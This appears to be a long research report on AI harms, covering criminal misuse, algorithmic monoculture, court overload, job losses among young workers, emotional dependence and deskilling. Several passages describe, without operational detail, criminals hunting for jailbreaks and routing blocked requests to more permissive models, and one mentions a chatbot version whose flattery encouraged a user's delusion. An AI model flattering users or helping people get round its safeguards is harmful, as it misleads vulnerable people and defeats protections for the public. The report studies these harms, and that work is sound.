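Much of the disagreement arises because the sources describe different people. A studio with its own developers and paid staff has no reason to ask strangers on a forum how to run a romance scam. Spies have even less to do with the forum economy. They want information, so they are hardly affected by the shortage of ways to cash out that limits so much fraud. AI could therefore transform espionage years before it makes much difference to ordinary cybercrime.

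Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. The September report covers at most ten days of the period that Hughes and colleagues studied, so it cannot contradict their findings about 2025. They allowed for later change, writing that a major innovation might spread beyond its niche in 2026. But the study of 832 accounts overlaps with theirs by about nine months, so dates don't explain the disagreement between those two.

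The way cases are selected can also distort the evidence. In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) observe that people describe almost every cybercrime as "sophisticated" and explain how incentives encourage them to exaggerate very ordinary events. Anthropic's investigators look for dangerous users, and the company acknowledges that its published cases "aren't typical misuse". Hughes and colleagues had the same problem. The threads their AI model selected were longer and more detailed than the random ones, but gave what they call a "wholly misleading" picture of what forum members were doing.

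The September report is good evidence that serious misuse exists and that its methods have changed. Selecting which cases to report could not have produced the 25,000 people who talked to a dating-app persona. But selection can make rare cases look common, so the report is poor evidence of how much misuse there is. The forum studies are better evidence of what is typical, though only for the narrower group they cover.

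Figures from security companies would help if they were reliable. Dupont and colleagues mention an MIT Sloan School of Management report's claim that AI was involved in 80 percent of ransomware, which experienced security professionals quickly debunked. They give more weight to an early finding from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracking company, that AI tools make online scams much larger and more profitable. That finding is worth following up, but the most successful gangs may also be the first to buy new tools, in which case AI would be a sign of their success as well as a cause.

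Official crime statistics cannot easily settle the question either, because total fraud is so large. Suppose AI doubled the output of gangs that commit 5 percent of all fraud. Total fraud would rise by only 5 percent, and a new banking rule or a change in how many victims go to the police could produce or conceal a change of that size. Victims asked whether the criminal used AI could report only what they had noticed. Hughes and colleagues cite a study that found more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before, but much else changed over those years, including the price of cryptocurrency.

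Ordinary cybercriminals probably got little out of AI up to the end of 2025, while better-organised groups were already getting more. Some real growth in AI-assisted hacking since then also seems likely, because the kind of work changed as well as the risk scores. Nobody has published figures showing how large that growth is.

### How little the start of an S-curve reveals

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, with slow early growth, a steep middle and a levelling off. A common formula for the number of users at time t is

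N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

K is the final level, r is the early growth rate, and m is the time at which use reaches half of K. While N is far below K, the formula is approximately Ke^(−rm) × e^(rt). An observer can then estimate r from how fast the numbers grow, but cannot separate K from m. The early numbers look nearly the same whether use will level off soon at a low level or much later at a high one.

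In each of two hypothetical worlds, ten criminal groups use AI effectively at the start, and the number initially doubles every six months. Use levels off at 1,000 groups in one world and 100,000 in the other. These figures are illustrative.

| Years since start | Groups if the final level is 1,000 | Groups if the final level is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 39 | 40 |
| 2 | 139 | 160 |
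| 3 | 393 | 636 |
| 5 | 912 | 9,290 |
| 7 | 994 | 62,100 |

After one year the two worlds differ by one group. After two years they differ by about 15 percent, and a modest change in how many groups investigators detect could easily hide that difference. The gap becomes obvious in the third year or later, and by the seventh the second world has more than sixty times as many groups. An official who waited for a clear difference would be dealing with hundreds of established businesses by then.

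Rogers's adopter categories do not solve this problem. They define the first 2.5 percent of adopters as "innovators" and the next 13.5 percent as "early adopters". Forty groups would be 4 percent of an eventual 1,000 adopters but only 0.04 percent of 100,000, so nobody can place them on the curve without knowing the eventual total. Dupont and colleagues therefore say it is too early to predict how steep or flat the curve of criminal AI adoption will be.

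The final level can also change along the way. Before cryptocurrency was easy to use, the difficulty of collecting ransoms limited ransomware, and a forecast based on the number of victims at the time would have missed the growth that followed. For criminal use of AI, the equivalent might be agents that can do more of the work unaided, or a new way of moving money that is unrelated to AI.

None of this shows that misuse will take off. Most criminal innovations fail, and a third scenario, in which use peaks at 50 groups and then dies away, would look much like the other two in its first months. Low early misuse is evidence that a new model doesn't immediately cause a crime wave, but it is very little help in predicting the level of misuse five years later.

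### Reasons misuse might stay low

Hughes and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their data and sum up their advice to governments and industry as "don't panic". They report "compelling evidence" that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale. Since late 2024, forum members had complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. The models they could run on their own computers were slower and much less useful. A determined criminal can put up with these problems, but they are a serious nuisance for anyone building a dependable service for thousands of customers.

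They also point out that the price of illicit services could indicate how well safeguards work. If people pay a dollar for a fake nude picture, that suggests they cannot easily make one for free. A regulator could track such prices without access to a developer's logs.

The September report partly supports them. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who worked on a dangerous form of bird flu and used only the company's weakest class of models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic does not allege that the researcher meant harm. Employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu likewise gave up trying to extract hacking abilities from Fable and turned to models with safeguards they judged weaker. In both cases the safeguards reduced what people could get but did not make them stop.

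Saturation may limit misuse as well. Forum members who ran spam websites reported falling income, because people now ask chatbots for answers instead of searching the web. Romance scammers complained that victims had grown suspicious of automated messages and that some lonely people preferred to talk to an honest chatbot. Some scammers had gone back to slower, more personal conversations with fewer victims.

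But saturation limits profits before it limits harm. When each spam page earns less, its owner may give up or publish ten times as many, and Hughes and colleagues saw people trying to publish more. Harm to the public can therefore rise even as profits fall. Saturation also does little to restrain people who aren't motivated by money, such as spies, activists and men who harass women.

Safeguards limit misuse only while developers keep them in place. In early 2026 an image generator built into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, let users make sexualised pictures of real people with very few restrictions. Users no longer needed to find a specialist seller or learn a jailbreak, and the resulting abuse led to calls to ban the platform. Misuse had stayed relatively low for years partly because of this barrier, which a single company could remove for its own users at any time. Open-weight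 models may remove it more widely as they improve.

Criminals also do not start over when a new model comes out. The dating studio already used models from several developers for different jobs, so it could replace one without rebuilding its apps or finding new victims. Another operator in the September report ran a platform that let life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude use AI. Anthropic banned the operator, but it returned within days and changed the platform to send sensitive requests to more permissive models. Much of what criminals slowly learned from 2023 to 2025 was which uses make money and how to organise them, and those lessons still apply when the next model arrives. Regulators may have much less time with that model than they had with the first chatbots.

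## Harms that appear only at high levels of adoption

Some harms arise only because many people use a system. For example, a tenant might use a chatbot to draft a sound lawsuit against a landlord, and may deserve to win. If a million tenants do the same in one year, the courts may need many years to hear all the cases. A developer might find a criminal's request for help with a scam in its logs, but it could read every one of the tenants' conversations and find nothing wrong.

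Wide use creates these harms, so they may not exist yet when a pilot ends. They differ from the rare failures in ChatGPT, which were existing faults that wide use made easier to find. They also differ from injuries that build up in one user over time, which would occur even if nobody else used the system.

### Many decisions resting on the same few models

An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant does limited damage as long as the next employer makes different mistakes. If both use the same screening software, the second will probably reject the applicant too. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, it is usually called "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently detected a mental health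 condition.

The best evidence from real decisions predates most use of chatbots. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used algorithms from one company, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. When the algorithm's recommendation was negative, usually no person looked at the application.

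Of the people who applied for four positions, the algorithms rejected 10 percent from all four. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42 percent, about 3 percent would have been rejected from all four. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were rejected from all ten, compared with roughly one in 6,000 if the decisions had been independent. Very few people applied to different employers that used the same model, but pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone in later applications.

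Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. This probably makes ordinary hiring look more independent than it is, because the invented applications were similarly appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ways that any employer might notice. Still, no single employer could have seen the pattern in its own records. Finding it required the vendor's data on all of them, and the paper came out three and a half years after the data ended.

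Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms' choices had been independent.

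Those 20 firms were all filling the same job, though. If they had all ranked the applicants perfectly, they would have interviewed the same people and left out 75 percent, so exclusion isn't by itself evidence of error. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on the choice of baseline. Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Kim and colleagues also report an argument from earlier theoretical work that monoculture may change who gets hired more than how many people get hired.

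Shared errors matter most when people use one model to check another. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that n forecasters are worth if their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them are as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, which makes the three together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of that correlation is built into the measure, since two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating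 Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) provides a cleaner test, using programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Having the programs vote improved results by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent, and no group of models beat the best single one.

These findings establish that the models share errors, but the evidence that those errors have spread to human decisions is weaker. Spiro looked for such evidence among forecasters on the website Metaculus after ChatGPT's release and found no significant effect, but the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

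### Institutions that have to read everything

Courts can read every lawsuit partly because lawsuits take effort to write. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. People without lawyers accounted for a steady 11 percent or so of cases for two decades, then 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of other cases had stayed the same, their cases would have increased by about 60 percent.

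The increase came in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to explain clearly what happened. Shah and Levy found almost no increase in patent or securities cases, which need sustained expertise. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of docket entries from self-represented cases in their first 180 days was 158 percent above the average before AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or other item that takes up the court's time. The cases were not ending any sooner, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

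Whether AI caused the increase is harder to establish. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints, and it flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors are unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* supports this objection with results from state court, where one detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Stanford calibrated its own method on filings known to contain AI-invented citations and found signs of AI in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints it examined from 2026.

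The evidence that self-represented cases grew doesn't depend on any detector. But Shah and Levy have no comparison group, because everybody with an internet connection got access to each model at the same time. They instead compare the growth with the twenty stable years before it, and they do not claim to have proved the cause.

They also found little sign that the quality of the cases had changed. Many of the new litigants may have had good claims but no money for a lawyer, in which case AI is giving them the access to the courts that the legal system promised and failed to deliver. But if the courts can't keep up, everyone will face delays. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Susan Griffin, a judge on British Columbia's highest court, gave litigants that warning in October.

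Courts noticed a different problem with AI much faster. By April 2026, a researcher in Paris had counted more than 1,200 cases in which courts penalised people for AI-generated errors, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). An invented citation is a defect in one document, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for it. Shah and Levy needed two decades of administrative records to establish the growth in volume.

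Recruiters, journals and volunteer-run software projects also have to read what people send them, but few keep records as good as the courts'. Shah and Levy recall that *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023 and temporarily stopped accepting new ones, which a court can't do.

In science, testing is the scarce resource. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Yet Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall notes that the survey recruited through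 online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A scientist may be better off with more ideas to choose from, but a longer list becomes a problem if good ideas wait behind weak ones, or if reviewers have to sort them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that science will need new ways to keep peer review working.

### Less variety in what people write

A writer who takes an idea from a chatbot may write a better story and lose nothing. The harm, if any, is that other writers get the same idea. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of research papers on human-computer interaction, reviews the evidence. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers with access to a model's ideas wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Padmakumar and He found that different people's essays also became more alike when they wrote with a model. Sourati and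 colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and concluded that the style had converged while the core content stayed the same.

Jiang and colleagues (2025) claimed that different models have merged into an "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and added eleven topics. They found a river in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers about time, but a weaver in only 13.6 percent. A sculptor and a pickpocket were both more common than the weaver, and the answers included many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics.

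Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline, as Jo did. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to look different. Schaeffer's team instead took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 percent of these still passed the original threshold for similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Neither study collected people's metaphors about time for comparison, and many people would surely have said "a river" too.

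Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts made the answers more varied. Changing the prompt takes little effort, but an individual has little reason to do it, because the first answer is good enough and they can't see that thousands of others have received the same one.

### The youngest workers

AI can also displace workers without anything going wrong in a conversation. A company whose staff get more done with AI may not advertise a junior post next year. The person who would have got the job never learns that it would have existed, and nobody complains.

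The most closely watched evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025, and there is no comparable gap among older workers.

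The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. There was no sign that more of them were leaving, and pay didn't change much. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT's release, particularly around the pandemic. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points. It halves to 9 points after adjusting for how many people in each occupation went to college. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education could be the true explanation, or it could be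 how AI has its effect, since models are good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in the ADP sample.

Other researchers see no AI effect yet. *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* (2026) cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no clear link between AI exposure and employment up to August 2025, and a New York Fed study of job postings, which found that the decline in exposed roles began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that there is no widespread displacement, even though they estimate that close to half of American workers use AI. Total employment in their sample rose by 6 percent over the period, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

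The two findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the more exposed jobs. Therefore, even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap would amount to about 1 percent of all employment. An official who watched only total employment would probably miss it.

### Why a pilot misleads

Some of these harms depend on two or more users doing the same thing, so they grow faster than adoption does. Suppose a fraction p of a country's students ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time, and it gives 80 percent of them a river. Ignoring students who would have thought of a river anyway, the chance that two essays picked at random both use the chatbot's river is (0.8p)². At full adoption that is 64 percent. At 5 percent adoption it is 0.16 percent, which is too low for a teacher to notice.

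If harm grows with the square of adoption, then at 5 percent adoption it is 0.25 percent of what it would be at full adoption. An analyst who measures that harm exactly in a flawless pilot, then multiplies by 20 to scale it in proportion to adoption, will still predict only a twentieth of the eventual harm.

Harm can rise much more steeply with adoption. If a model always rejects a certain applicant, who applies to ten employers at random, the chance that all ten use that model is a¹⁰, where a is the share of employers that use it.

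| Adoption | Harm in proportion to adoption | Harm growing with the square | Harm growing with the tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% | Almost zero |
| 25% | 25% | 6% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These curves are illustrations, and nobody has measured the true ones. Some harms may grow more slowly than adoption, for instance if the easiest jobs to replace go first, and then projecting from a pilot would overstate the harm at wider adoption. A single result at 5 percent adoption fits any of these curves.

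A comparison group doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse. Experimenters normally assume that giving something to one person has no effect on the people who don't get it. Statisticians call such an effect interference. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and an experimenter gives half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. The people with the tool get seven of the jobs and the rest get three, so the tool seems to have more than doubled an applicant's chances. But if all 100 had the tool, there would still be only ten jobs, so the experiment measured a transfer of jobs from one group to the other.

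Interference can also hide a harm completely. If AI-drafted lawsuits lengthen the average wait in a court from 12 months to 14, litigants who used AI and litigants who didn't will both wait 14 months. The comparison shows no difference, although everyone is two months worse off. (Experiments that vary adoption between whole courts or towns can reduce this problem.)

Labour studies constantly face the problem that a change affects the comparison group too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this as one difficulty in comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. If an adopter grows by taking its rivals' customers, and the rivals cut staff, adoption will look good for employment even if total employment falls. Their comparison between occupations may have a milder version of the problem. Some young people who can't find a job in an occupation exposed to AI presumably take one in a less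 exposed occupation, which raises employment in the comparison group and makes the gap between the groups larger than the overall loss of jobs.

### How much warning gradual release gives

Iterative deployment increases capability gradually, but these harms depend on how widely people use the technology. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o reached all of ChatGPT's users in two days. Releasing a slightly better model to hundreds of millions of people is a small step in capability but a very large one in access. A restricted release to a hundred vetted users wouldn't reveal these harms, because a hundred people can't file enough cases to overwhelm a court system. After a wide release, employers, litigants and students adopt the technology gradually, but no developer or regulator sets the pace.

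Slow adoption can still give warning if the harm rises smoothly and somebody is measuring it. If harm grows with the square of adoption, it quadruples when adoption goes from 5 to 10 percent, and an analyst who saw this would know that harm was not proportional to adoption. But it is difficult to distinguish 0.25 percent of the full harm from 1 percent when so much else changes over the same months. The analyst would also need records from before the technology arrived, which the federal courts and ADP had. There seem to be no such records of how varied people's writing was, which is partly why the argument about the Hivemind is over a missing human baseline.

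On this view, the payroll study is a fair example of a warning that worked. It showed a possible effect on one age group while total employment was still growing, and its figures are now updated regularly. Almost four years after ChatGPT's release, however, it is still disputed whether AI is the cause.

Harms with a threshold are harder to see coming. In a simple textbook model of a queue, with one judge and cases arriving at random, the average time a case takes from filing to decision is

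(time the judge spends on a case) / (1 − load),

where load is the share of the judge's capacity in use. At 80 percent load, a case takes five times as long as the work on it. At 90 percent it takes ten times as long, and at 95 percent twenty. Above 100 percent the backlog grows every month until somebody adds capacity or people give up filing. A court could absorb years of rising use with tolerable delays, then see them double after an increase in filings no bigger than the previous ones.

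Correlated failure may give even less warning, because it needs a trigger as well as high adoption. If most banks used models with the same blind spot, no harm would appear until the models misjudged a situation, and then those banks would all make the same mistake at once. Regulators could learn little about the size of the eventual loss from years without an incident.

For both kinds of harm, a regulator can learn more by measuring how close the danger is than by waiting for the harm to appear. The load on judges, or the share of employers that depend on one screening vendor, can be alarmingly high while delays and rejections still look normal.

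## Harms that build up slowly in users

Some harms depend on how long one person uses a system. A student who has a chatbot do their algebra homework for a year may reach the exam unable to solve an equation, although no single conversation looks harmful. When a harm takes longer to appear than the gap between releases, the developer replaces the model before anyone can measure the harm.

### Why a release cycle of months misses slow harms

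OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares a version of GPT-5 released on 15 August with one dated 3 October, seven weeks later. At that pace, a study that followed users for a year would cover about seven versions, and its result would combine their effects.

How well evidence about old models applies to new ones depends on the cause of the harm. If people lose touch with friends because a chatbot is always available, the evidence still applies, because new versions are always available too. If one version's flattery encouraged a delusion, the next version may be better or worse. Researchers often don't know in advance which kind of harm they are studying.

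Users also change products. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, and contacted them again about 12 months later. Only 439 answered, and 108 of those had stopped using the service. That left the researchers with 331 long-term users to study, or 28 percent of the original group. The people the chatbots harmed most may have quit the service or stopped answering surveys.

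The third difficulty is finding people to compare users with. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised chatbots affect people over repeated sessions, cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI daily. While most people don't use AI, researchers can find non-users who resemble users. Once nine in ten people use it, the rest may be unusually old, poor, ill or hostile to technology. Suppose 40 percent of these non-users are lonely for reasons unrelated to AI, while 25 percent of users are lonely and only 20 percent would have been without AI. A simple comparison would suggest that AI protects against loneliness, even though it has made one user in twenty lonely.

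Researchers can avoid this problem by taking AI away from a random group of users. But this experiment detects only harms that start to reverse when the AI is gone. For example, someone who goes two weeks without a chatbot might start seeing their friends again, but they won't have learned the algebra they missed.

### Emotional dependence

The best-known experiment on emotional effects came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which differed in whether people typed or spoke and in what they discussed.

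People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The associations were small. The coefficient on daily use was 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 for emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. More importantly, the participants chose how long to talk, so the link may exist because lonely people talk more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

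The March 2025 version also reported that voice users did better than text users. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), an updated version found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes remains, but the experiment did not randomise heavy use.

Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes of exposure a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole study. The results can't be expected to show what an hour a day does over two years.

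A companion paper gives a reason to look beyond averages. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. Trials are bad at finding harm that is concentrated in this way. As a rule of thumb, a simple experiment needs about

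16 / d²

people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of d standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores differ.) An effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600 people per group. If a chatbot made one user in 100 worse by a full standard deviation and left everybody else alone, the average would move by only 0.01, and the trial would need 160,000 people per group.

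A developer can look for those few users directly. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 percent showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring, these shares would be about 350,000 people in the first group and 750,000 in each of the other two. OpenAI warned that its detection produces false positives and that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improve.

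These are counts of people in trouble, not of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and a weekly snapshot can't distinguish people who were already ill when they started using ChatGPT from people who got worse over a year of use. Following the same accounts over time would help. OpenAI also reported that 65 to 80 percent fewer replies fell short of its guidelines after an update, but it did not report whether users fared better. OpenAI only then added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. In a later post, OpenAI called recognising risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

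Later studies have followed people for longer or taken away their access to AI. Among the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues could still reach after a year, those who had stayed closely engaged with chatbots had somewhat lower well-being and spent less time with other people. Heavy use at the start did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later. The study was observational and measured time with other people and well-being in the same final survey, so unhappiness may have come first.

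The strongest evidence that ordinary AI use affects loneliness comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. One group lost access to more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks, and the other lost access for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. That group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead of AI.

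With a p-value of 0.028, the true effect could be close to zero. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings, and people too attached to AI to give it up for $40 a week did not take part. Zhao and colleagues found no effect on emotional state or broader well-being. Two weeks after the block ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16, though only 442 people answered that survey.

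Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, whereas time spent on AI each day made no difference. This suggests an effect that accumulates, although people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

Other experiments have found little or nothing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. By rule of thumb, a trial that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, although repeated surveys help it detect smaller ones. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more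 habit-forming than the companion. A much larger experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), enrolled 2,028 people in its study of repeated conversations. Zhao and colleagues cite it among studies that found limited evidence of changes in well-being.

AI companions may help some people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a survey in Guangzhou in which those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. Among the people who used AI this way, those more dependent on it were lonelier. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether AI caused either difference.

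The trials suggest that a few weeks of chatbot use has a small average effect on emotional health. None lasted long enough to show the effects of years of use. Some legislatures passed laws on companion chatbots before the 2026 results appeared.

### Loss of professional skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced one in late 2021 and used it only on some days.

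*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Across 1,443 patients, their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

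The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of similar clinics without AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the abilities of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI use. They suggest that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused. Concentration might return soon after a clinic removes the AI, which would make its loss less serious than a loss of ability.

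*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested the effect of removing AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
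|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. Once they no longer had it, neither Norwegian group differed significantly from its starting point. The apparent gain in the last row nearly vanishes after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors. This is reassuring, but the two studies tested different conditions. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians no longer used it. The Norwegian study also had no control group, and its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp.

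The Polish figures also show how a slow harm can distort a randomised trial. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on the clinics' AI days and 22.4 percent on other days, so AI appeared to help. But both rates were below the 28.4 percent from before the clinics introduced AI, though the shortfall on AI days could have been chance. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial in which the same doctors work both with and without AI will overstate its benefit.

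The evidence of benefit is still much stronger. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut screen-reading work by 44 percent. Sánchez found only one study of lost skill in medicine, the Polish one. Part of the reason for the imbalance is that the sample size depends on the number of patients in a detection trial but on the number of doctors in a study of skill, and the Polish and Norwegian studies had 32 doctors between them.

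### Learning with AI, and then without it

Randomised evidence on learning came sooner, because a teacher can set an exam within weeks. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 for their paper *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). The study involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

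One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which guided students through the steps and had safeguards meant to protect learning. In practice sessions, students using GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher.

When the researchers then took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, which had never had AI. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". If they had measured only performance during practice, GPT Base would have looked like a success.

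GPT Tutor's result is encouraging because it shows that a different design can largely prevent the harm. The benefit was limited, though, since a very large gain during practice produced no clear gain on the exam.

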